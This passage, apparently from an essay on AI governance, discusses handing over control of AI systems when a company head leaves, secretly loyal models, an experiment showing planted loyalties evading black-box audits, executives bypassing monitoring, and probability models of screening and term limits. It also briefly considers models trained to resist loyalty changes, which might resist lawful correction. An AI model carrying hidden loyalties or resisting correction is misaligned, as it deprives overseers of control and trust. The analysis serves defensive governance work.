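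Rotation would have a drawback here too, because new assessors would have to learn the company's systems. Suppose that takes six months. If METR replaced each of its six people at Anthropic every three years, an average of one would be learning at any time. If it replaced them every year, an average of three would be learning, and they would have to ask Anthropic's engineers to explain a great deal. A three-year limit with two replacements a year would keep most of the expertise while breaking up long relationships.

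METR works at both companies and could move people from one to the other. This would show whether new assessors judge a company differently, as alternating examiners did with American banks. The companies would probably object, because each would be admitting someone who had just seen a competitor's secrets. Assessors could instead spend several months away from confidential work between postings.

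Rotating individual assessors would not remove pressure on the organisation that employs them. METR could send new people every year and still worry that an AI company would deny it access after a harsh report. A regulator could address this by assigning assessors by lot from a list of qualified organisations and fixing the length of each assignment. The company could then neither choose a lenient assessor nor end a critical one's work early.

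## Handing over control of an AI system when a controller leaves

The head of an AI company can resign on the agreed day and still control its systems. A working password, a private copy of the model or a model trained to favour the former head might be enough. Vladimir Putin needed a cooperative successor to keep control after 2008, but a departing controller of AI might keep control without the successor knowing.

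For a term to end in fact, the successor has to take over five things:

| What changes hands | How the successor can check | What the predecessor could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and signing keys | Issue new ones, cancel the old ones and confirm that they fail | An overlooked administrator account or an uncancelled key |
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Compare the running model with an approved version and search the records for copies | A copy on computers elsewhere |
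| Instructions and written rules | Read them and compare them with the approved text | An instruction that favours one named person |
| Agents still working under old orders | Stop them and restart only those with new orders | An agent on an outside computer or a task set to start later |
| Any loyalty trained into the model | Test the model and examine how the company trained it | The loyalty itself, perhaps in later models too |

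Accounts and keys are the easiest to transfer, and governments and internet engineers have long experience of similar handovers.

### Nuclear codes at noon on inauguration day

The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This authority comes with the constitutional role of commander in chief (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024). A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase containing strike plans and communications equipment. The president also has a card of codes, nicknamed the "biscuit", to show the military that an order is genuine.

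The outgoing president normally attends the inauguration, so the nuclear football only has to move from one aide to another. In January 2021 Donald Trump, still president, flew to Florida instead and took his football and card with him, but Joe Biden needed both in Washington from noon. Space War's *Delicate dance handing off the US nuclear football* reports that this was the first transfer of power with a second active football ready. The NZ Herald reported that Trump's codes stopped working at noon. Scott Sagan, a Stanford expert on nuclear command, saw no technical reason for the handover to fail but thought Trump's absence added some risk.

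Trump did not have to return anything, because the military would no longer accept his codes. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, distinguishes the authority to launch a weapon from the capability to do so. The armed forces keep the weapons, so a former president with an old card cannot launch them.

Codes that expire also provide some protection when people are careless. In 2000, an aide to President Bill Clinton lost track of the card holding the nuclear codes, according to Hugh Shelton, then the country's most senior military officer. An official was supposed to inspect the card every 30 days and replace it every four months, Shelton writes in The History Reader's *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?* The aide kept putting the inspector off by saying that Clinton had the codes and was busy. The loss was discovered only when the codes were due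 for replacement, according to SBS's *Nuclear codes 'lost' during Clinton reign*. Another officer's memoir says the codes went missing in 1998, and CBS News could not tell whether the two men were describing the same incident.

An AI company could likewise give its executives access that expires unless someone renews it. Otherwise, an executive who leaves could keep access through an account that someone forgot to cancel.

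### Changing the internet's root key

The internet's domain name system finds the computer behind a web address. The computers that look up addresses, called resolvers, use digital signatures to detect forged answers. They trace these signatures back to a single root key, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages.

IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year to use the key, and representatives of the wider internet community take part. At each ceremony, participants sign the working keys that will protect the root for the next three months, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. In 2018, seven key-holders shared a backup of the private key, according to PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN*.

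The latest change of root key follows this timetable:

1. In April 2024, IANA generated the new key at a ceremony.
2. On 11 January 2025, it published the new key alongside the old one. Resolvers that update automatically had to observe the new key for 30 days before trusting it.
3. On 11 October 2026, it began signing with the new key.
4. On 11 January 2027, it is due to revoke the old key.
5. On 29 April 2027, it plans to delete the old key and retire related materials.

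On 15 October, the internet body ICANN announced that the switch to the new key had gone as planned, but that it was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). In July, ICANN had found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status already recognised the new key.

Publishing the new key early let ICANN check whether others were ready. In 2017 it postponed the first key change for a year because of confusing signals from the root server system, according to ICANN's *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps* (2018). A drawback of being able to postpone is that keys can stay in use longer than intended. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the intended life of a key as five years, but each of the first two lasted about eight.

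Changing the root key is an imperfect model for replacing an unwilling controller, because the same organisation is in charge before and after. Resolvers that update automatically also use the old key to verify the new one, so whoever holds the old key must cooperate. However, IANA did replace four individual officers between October 2024 and November 2025, never more than two at one ceremony, so experienced people were always present.

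An AI company might use a signing key to mark software updates as genuine. A former executive who kept the key could send out an update that customers' machines would accept, so those machines have to be configured to reject the old key.

The successor also needs a complete list of accounts and keys, preferably from someone other than the predecessor. Banerjee and Aarne warn in *AI Integrity* (2026) that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

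### A copy of the weights outlasts the term

Former controllers who keep a copy of an AI system's weights can run it as well as they could before they left, if they have enough computing power. Unlike an old launch code, which is useless because the military refuses it, the copy works without anyone else's acceptance. The successor still has the original weights, so nothing appears to be missing.

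Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the model in use with a reference fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights. If someone changes the weights, the fingerprint changes. A match shows that the company is running the version it approved, but gives no information about copies elsewhere or about tampering before approval. The method also fails during training, because the weights change constantly.

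The successor has to rely on records of who opened or moved the files to look for copies. A copy may still exist even if the records show nothing suspicious, so preventing copying is more useful than searching for copies on the last day.

Shared custody is one way to prevent copying. The company could encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among seven people so that any five could unlock them. A controller who held one share would need four accomplices, and the company could still recover the weights if two people lost their shares. But the weights have to be decrypted while the system runs, and someone who controls the computers then may be able to copy them. The company therefore also needs strict limits on what data can leave those computers.

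A stolen copy becomes outdated. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. At that rate, the newest models would be eight times as capable as the copy after a year, on the measure used. This helps defenders who have newer models, but the copy can still do any harm it could do when it was stolen. Whoever has the copy also needs computers to run it, and a cloud provider can refuse to supply them.

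### Old instructions and 30,000 agents

Companies give their models standing instructions, which the models receive before a user's request. They may also train them to follow a longer set of written rules. A successor can read both, provided they cover every version of the model in use, including those only staff can reach. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker might swap the standing instructions instead of the weights, so the company should fingerprint the instructions too.

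Rules about whom a model obeys should name an office and specify who decides who holds it. If a model is instructed to obey "the chief executive appointed by the board", it should obey the next chief executive once the board appoints one. If the instruction names a person, someone has to find and change it when that person leaves. Publishing the rules would let outsiders notice if they favour a particular person, and would give auditors a text to test the model against. But an executive who wants secret control can leave the published rules alone and influence the model in another way.

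Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder to check because there are so many. According to Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. A successor who spent five minutes reviewing each would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Automated monitors at the company flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

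Making every agent's permissions expire with the controller's term would be safer. Staff could arrange in advance for essential agents, such as those defending the company's network, to keep running, and could restart others once they had confirmed their purpose. Expiry would not stop an agent that the former controller had moved to an outside computer, although cancelling the agent's passwords would limit what it could reach.

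The successor can also read the predecessor's orders, which are far fewer than the agents' actions. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, recommends monitoring what people tell AI researchers to do, since an attacker would have to describe the plan in fairly plain language. Records of these orders help only if the predecessor could not avoid or erase them, and Banerjee notes that executives may be able to bypass monitoring.

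Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned with "handoff", in which companies delegate AI research to AI agents. They report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but AI companies expect that agents will become able to run the whole process between 2027 and 2028. If companies let them, a new chief executive could receive every password and still have little control over what the company builds.

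### Loyalty trained into the model

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or organisation and hidden this from the people who use or check it. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that secret loyalties need technical defences, because public scrutiny can deal only with loyalties people see.

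In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, recounts that the company said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that explanation is right, a model can defer to its owner without being told to, and might continue after the owner leaves. The case does not show that anyone deliberately made Grok 4 loyal to Musk.

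Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty in AI models to see whether auditors could find it. They trained small, freely available models to favour one politician in certain situations and behave normally otherwise. The three main models favoured the politician in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour, and very rarely in others.

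The auditors could question the models but could not look inside them. They used five methods on seven trained models and collected 30 answers for each combination. Before they knew which politician a model favoured, none of the roughly 3,000 answers revealed the loyalty. Once they knew, at most five out of 30 answers did.

An auditor may need only one revealing answer to start an investigation, so even five out of 30 may be enough. Direct questions about the right politician produced at least three revealing answers from each of the three main models. For three other versions, no method produced more than one, and one version never gave a revealing answer.

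Auditors can also raise false alarms. In one test, an automated auditor that knew all about the loyalty drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of conversations, and from the same model without the secret training in 70%. A successor should therefore compare how a model treats the former controller with how it treats similar people, to reduce the risk of suspecting an innocent predecessor.

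Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of 100 training conversations for anything worrying. When one conversation in eight was planted, seven got the highest rating, and five of those were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, three got the highest rating, and one of those was planted. These counts are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade such a check. They did not test methods that examine a model's inner workings, which may do better. Their models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how well a leading company's model could hide a loyalty.

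When a controller leaves, auditors checking the AI system for a secret loyalty can start with that person as a likely suspect. Banerjee estimates that about 25 people are high-priority suspects for any secret loyalty, including company leaders and senior officials of several governments. Adding every insider with access to training would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000.

Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted them all. But this works only if the models are similarly capable, and he thinks one company will probably get far ahead of the others.

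Replacing an AI model may not remove a secret loyalty to its former controller. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a chief executive could order AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and how those models could then pass the loyalty on to the generation after. A new controller therefore has to ask which systems helped build the replacement model, and may need to rebuild it with tools from elsewhere.

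### Training records and outside audits

A complete record of training would help auditors find out when a model changed and who ordered the change. Banerjee and Aarne say this could involve saving the weights, data and other details at every step. That would take an enormous amount of storage, and they say nobody yet has a practical way to do it at full scale. Repeating a training run also does not normally produce exactly the same model, so a difference between the original and the repeat does not prove tampering.

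A simpler record would still be useful. It could list who changed the training data, who approved each release and what tests the model had passed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping logs that nobody can alter and having several people approve a release. Companies have been reluctant to adopt these measures, partly because both would slow them down. An outside body should keep a copy of the logs, because otherwise the departing controller may decide what the auditors see.

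An audit at every change of controller would resemble the Athenian examination of officials at the end of their year. It would be hard for a company to skip, and a successor could request it without accusing anyone. But a controller who knows the date can prepare for it, so auditors should also make surprise visits during the term. The company could stop retraining its models some weeks before the handover, so that the auditors examine the version the successor will receive.

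The auditors would also need their own tools. Kwon and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to training could corrupt the system that monitors the model as well. Even with good tools, auditors who find no loyalty cannot prove that none exists.

### When the successor has no right to the post

A fast and complete handover also helps someone who takes the post illegally. If every account, key and agent passes automatically to the new controller, that person only has to take control of the process that names the controller. In January 2021, Biden's nuclear football was waiting outside the Capitol, where a crowd had tried to stop the transfer of power two weeks earlier.

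Between the attack and the inauguration, the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, asked the country's top general, Mark Milley, to assure her that Trump could not use the nuclear codes. Milley made no commitment. He had no legal power to remove Trump from the chain of command unless the cabinet declared the president unable to serve or the Senate convicted him. Giving generals the power to withhold the codes from a dangerous president would also let them withhold the codes from the next president.

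People who share custody of a model's weights would face the same difficulty. If seven people share custody and five must agree to hand over control, any three can block the handover. Three honest people could then stop a usurper, but three friends of the old controller could also stop a lawful successor. Requiring six to agree would make a takeover harder, but then two people could block a proper handover. Several independent bodies could choose the seven and replace them at different times, so that neither the old controller nor the new one could fill most of the places.

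It would also help to end the old controller's access at once and have the new one wait perhaps 30 days before retraining the model or changing whom it obeys. A court could use that time to hear objections. American presidents receive nuclear authority immediately because they might have only minutes to answer an attack, as NTI's *A Second Grip on the Nuclear Football* explains. Few retraining decisions are that urgent. A new controller should still be able to stop a dangerous system on the first day.

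A delay is useful only if the court is independent and people obey its rulings. A model that follows whoever holds the office will also obey a usurper whom the courts have approved. Companies could instead train models to resist changes to their loyalties, but such a model might also resist a lawful successor trying to correct it. Banerjee considers a model that resists only attempts to give it secret loyalties, but is not sure that it would work.

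## Screening and turnover compared by calculation

Every handover brings in a new controller, who may be worse than the last. Whether frequent replacement makes a post safer depends on how well screening works, when people turn bad, and how quickly they can do harm. Most of the percentages below are assumptions, because nobody knows how many people would misuse control of a powerful AI system.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

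The standard worked example of screening is more than twenty years old. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) imagined a US agency that gives lie-detector tests to 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The agency can set the test to fail people readily, or to fail them only when the signs are strong:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who fail per spy caught |
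|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails people readily | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Fails few people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 20 |

The stricter standard of evidence in the bottom row classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly and still lets eight of the ten spies through. With the other setting, someone who fails has only a 0.5% chance of being a spy. If a share *p* of people are bad, and the test fails a share *s* of the bad ones and a share *f* of the good ones, the chance that a person who fails is bad is

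ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f].

The result is low because *p* is only one in a thousand. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees were spies, the same test would catch 800 of them and fail 1,440 loyal people, so more than a third of those who failed would be spies.

The council's example assumed that the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This favored the polygraph, since the median in laboratory studies was 0.86. Most of those studies asked people about a mock crime that some of them had just committed. The council expected the polygraph to be less accurate in real screening, especially against spies who had trained for the test.

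Ana Montes had such training from Cuban intelligence, which gave her practice polygraphs in 1985 (Herbig 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*). She became the top official on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and passed secrets to Havana for 17 years.

Newer figures give little sign that screening has improved much. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 frauds people committed against the organisations they worked for. In 64% of cases the organisation had run a background check before hiring the culprit, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. Often there was probably nothing to find, since only 4% of culprits had a previous fraud conviction. Of the 209 Americans in Herbig's study who committed espionage or related offences, 138 held a security clearance when they began. Neither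 source can measure how accurate screening is, because both leave out the people it kept from being hired.

Checks at hiring miss people who change later, so *Human Resources and Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020), from INSA, an American association of intelligence professionals, recommends continuous evaluation. According to *Federal Workforce*, a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, US officials say they have since enrolled all national security staff in continuous vetting, which looks for new warning signs throughout a career. It is hard to tell how well this works, because when GAO examined seven agencies' clearance data for one quarter of 2024, it found 86% of the data on continuous vetting inaccurate or incomplete.

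The job-board post *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* reports about 1.13 new alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled, which would be roughly 450 a year among 10,000 employees. If ten of those employees were spies, nearly all the alerts would have to be about something else, so investigators would face much the same problem as with the polygraph. ClearanceJobs' *Decoding the Polygraph* (2025) points out that federal agencies are not allowed to deny or revoke a clearance on polygraph readings alone.

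False alarms matter less when an organisation is choosing one person for a very powerful post. It can turn away one good candidate in six if plenty of others remain, and it can investigate the finalists for months. On the council's figures, rejecting everyone who failed the more sensitive test would reduce the share of spies from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,200. But a candidate for such a post would have more reason than an ordinary employee to prepare for the test, and might have a government's help.

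### One holder for 40 years, or ten for four years each

Suppose 1% of the people who enter a post are bad, a bad holder always acts, and one act is enough to do the harm. If one person holds the post for 40 years, the risk is 1%. If ten people hold it in turn, and their characters are independent of one another, the risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Screening that stops 80% of bad entrants cuts these risks to about 0.2% for one holder and 2% for ten. Ten screened holders therefore still carry about twice the risk of one unscreened holder.

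Now suppose instead that everyone arrives honest, but each honest holder has a 1% chance per year of turning bad and then stays bad until leaving. With a yearly rate *h* and a term of *T* years, the average share of the time that the post is in corrupt hands is

1 − (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ (hT).

This comes to 17.6% for a single 40-year term, or about seven years, and 2.0% for four-year terms, or less than ten months spread over the 40 years. Short terms do very well on this measure because they remove people who have turned, even if nobody has noticed.

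Shorter terms do not, however, change the chance that at least one holder turns. Someone is always in the post and has the same yearly risk, h, of turning, so the chance over 40 years is 1 − e^(−40h), or 33% when h is 0.01, whether there are ten short terms or one long one. If a holder who turns can act at once, and one act is enough to do the harm, the ten short terms are no safer.

This result depends on the risk being the same every year. If the risk started at zero and rose steadily with time in the post, so that a 40-year holder still had a 33% chance of turning, the chance that at least one of ten four-year holders turned would be only about 4%. Corruption through long friendships with contractors might follow this pattern. But if the shock of sudden power turned 5% of people within months of taking over, and nobody later, the risk would be 5% with one holder and 40% with ten. Screening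 could not prevent this, because these people would be honest when they applied. Wei Dai's worry about people who gain too much power too quickly is closer to this second case.

Repeated checks can partly replace short terms. If an annual check caught half of the corrupt holders, each would last about 18 months on average, and the post would be in corrupt hands about 1.5% of the time. That is slightly better than four-year terms, and the organisation would keep its experienced people. But this holds only if someone who passes one year is as likely as anyone else to be caught the next. If half of those who became corrupt could beat every check, as someone with Montes's training might, the post would be in corrupt hands almost 10% of the time, even if the next check caught all the others. A term limit removes corrupt holders whether or not they can beat the checks. Checks as sensitive as the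 council's would also fail an honest holder about six times in 40 years, so a failed check should lead to an investigation rather than dismissal.

### When harm grows with time in the post

Much corruption consists of many small thefts. The table shows the expected loss over 40 years (the average over many such posts), again assuming that 1% of entrants are bad and that nobody turns later.

| What a corrupt holder steals | One 40-year holder | Ten four-year holders |
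|---|---|---|
| $1 million every year | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| An amount that rises by $50,000 a year | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| $40 million soon after arriving | $400,000 | $4 million |

Each figure is the number of holders, times the chance that a holder is bad, times what a bad holder takes in one term. If a thief takes the same amount each year, ten holders include ten times as many thieves on average, but each has a tenth of the time to steal, so the expected loss stays the same. Rotation changes how that loss is spread, because one holder brings a 1% chance of losing $40 million, while ten bring a 9.6% chance of losing at least $4 million. An institution that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one should therefore prefer rotation.

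When theft grows with tenure, a bad holder takes *kT*²/2 in a term of *T* years, where *k* is the yearly increase. Dividing the 40 years among ten people then cuts the expected loss by nine tenths. Coviello and Gagliarducci's study of Italian mayors provides evidence of harm that grows in this way, since longer tenure also made a local firm more likely to win a contract.

Workplace fraud also seems to grow with tenure, but more slowly. In ACFE's survey, the median loss was $50,000 when the fraudster had been in the organisation for less than a year, $100,000 after one to five years, $138,000 after six to ten and $200,000 after more than ten. If a corrupt holder took these amounts each year, ten four-year holders would cost about half as much as one 40-year holder. This comparison may still overstate the benefit of rotation, because people who stay longer also tend to reach senior positions,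 and the median fraud by an owner or executive cost more than nine times as much as the median fraud by an ordinary employee.

Organisations that rotated jobs or required holidays had median losses 49% lower than those that did not. This is weak evidence that these controls reduce losses, because all 18 controls in the survey, including a code of conduct, were associated with lower losses. Careful organisations probably adopt more controls and also lose less for other reasons.

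### Seven seats

Sharing a post among several people can reduce the risk from a single act, which short terms alone cannot do. Suppose seven people must decide by majority, and each is corrupt with probability 10%. If the seats are independent, the chance of a corrupt majority is

Σ C(7, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9⁷⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 4 to 7,

which is about 0.27%. A single holder with the same failings would be corrupt 10% of the time. As with the Athenian boards of ten, this helps only if no member can do the harm alone, since the chance that at least one of the seven is corrupt is 52%. The benefit also shrinks quickly as people get worse. At 30% corrupt the chance of a corrupt majority is 13%, and at 60% it is 71%, worse than leaving the decision to one person. If great power corrupts most people, a larger board is no protection.

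Independence matters even more than the quality of the members. Suppose one person appoints all seven and has a 10% chance of being corrupt. A corrupt appointer picks only corrupt members, and an honest one picks only honest members. Each seat still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, exactly as before, but now all seven fail together:

| Who fills the seven seats | Chance of a corrupt majority |
|---|---|
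| One appointer | 10% |
| Four independent appointers, who fill two, two, two and one | 2.8% |
| Seven separate draws from a pool in which 10% are corrupt | 0.27% |

Staggered terms can produce the case in the middle row. If different people fill the seats as they fall vacant, as successive presidents do at the Federal Reserve, at least two of those people have to be corrupt before a majority of the members are. Staggering helps less if one party holds the presidency throughout, because the appointers are then not really independent.

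Selection by lot can produce the bottom row, because it takes the choice away from any appointer. It also stops members from putting friends into particular seats. In Herbig's study, relatives or friends had recruited 30 of the 87 offenders who did not volunteer. Montes was one of them, according to a US indictment that says her fellow student Marta Rita Velazquez recruited her for Cuba. A corrupt member of a board that chooses its own successors could recruit a friend in a similar way. Selection by lot would also make it hard for outsiders to know in advance whom to bribe, as in the election of a doge.

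Neither method keeps members independent after they join the board. One company might hint to all seven members that it could offer them jobs, or they might all rely on the same AI system for advice, and that system might have a secret loyalty. Even a 2% chance that something corrupts the whole board at once would raise the chance of a corrupt majority from 0.27% to about 2.3%, outweighing the rest of the calculation.

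Accomplices are common. ACFE found two or more culprits in 49% of its cases, and three or more in 31%. The median loss was $324,000 with three or more culprits and $55,000 with one. These cases include only frauds that were discovered and investigated, so they do not measure the chance that a corrupt official's colleague is also corrupt. But they do make it unwise to multiply small probabilities together as if members were corrupt independently. If only 1% of members were corrupt, the formula would put the chance of a corrupt majority at about one in three million, which is too low to believe for any real board.

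The voting rule also matters. Requiring five of seven votes, as in the earlier example of shared custody of a model's weights, cuts the chance that corrupt members can force an action through to about 0.02%, again assuming independence. But the chance that three or more members are corrupt, enough to block an action, is 2.6%. The rule therefore suits decisions such as releasing a new model, where a wrongful delay does less harm than a wrongful action, but not urgent repairs.

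### Changing one assumption at a time

The table gives the chance of irreversible harm within 40 years when some holders are corrupt on entry and others become corrupt later. In the first row, 1% of entrants are corrupt, honest holders become corrupt at a rate of 1% a year, and a single corrupt holder can do the harm immediately. Each later row makes only the stated change to the first row, except the last, which adds its change to the row above it.

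| Change | 40-year terms | Four-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 39% |
| 5% of entrants are bad | 36% | 60% |
| Screening stops 80% of bad entrants | 33% | 34% |
| Honest holders turn half as often | 19% | 26% |
| The harm takes two years to prepare | 32% | 26% |
| The harm takes five years to prepare | 30% | 0% |
| Former holders secretly keep their access | 34% | 90% |
| Seven independent members share the post, and the harm takes four of them | 18% | 0.2% |
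| The same, but each new board has a 1% chance that one corrupt person picks everyone | 19% | 10% |

Screening entrants does little to reduce the risk from someone who holds power for 40 years, because most of that risk arises after they take office. With four-year terms, screening removes nearly all the extra risk that turnover brings. An organisation that replaces people often therefore has more reason to screen them well.

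For a post with a single holder, whether turnover helps depends on how long a plot takes to prepare. In a four-year term, someone who turns bad in the third year cannot finish a plot that takes two years, and nobody can finish one that takes five. A coup that requires slowly recruiting colonels and officials takes years to prepare. If AI systems can replace those accomplices, as *AI-Enabled Coups* warns, preparation might take weeks, and the figures would be almost the same as those in the first row.

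The row for former holders assumes that they keep turning bad at the same rate after they leave. By the end, ten people have access instead of one, and frequent turnover has made the post far more dangerous. For a post that controls AI, a term limit without a complete handover could therefore be worse than no limit.

The largest improvement comes from combining short terms with shared authority. Compared with 40-year terms, four-year terms make a single holder slightly riskier but a board of seven about a hundred times safer. Over 40 years, members can become corrupt one after another until there are four, a majority. Four-year terms remove corrupt members before they can form one. In the model all seven leave together, which is simpler to calculate than staggered terms but would be a poor way to run a board that needs experience.

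Nearly all of that improvement depends on the members being chosen independently. Four-year terms produce ten boards, so a 1% chance at each change of board that one corrupt person picks every member raises the risk from 0.2% to 10%. For the control of powerful AI, who chooses the members and whether anyone can act without them probably matter more than whether they serve for four years or six.
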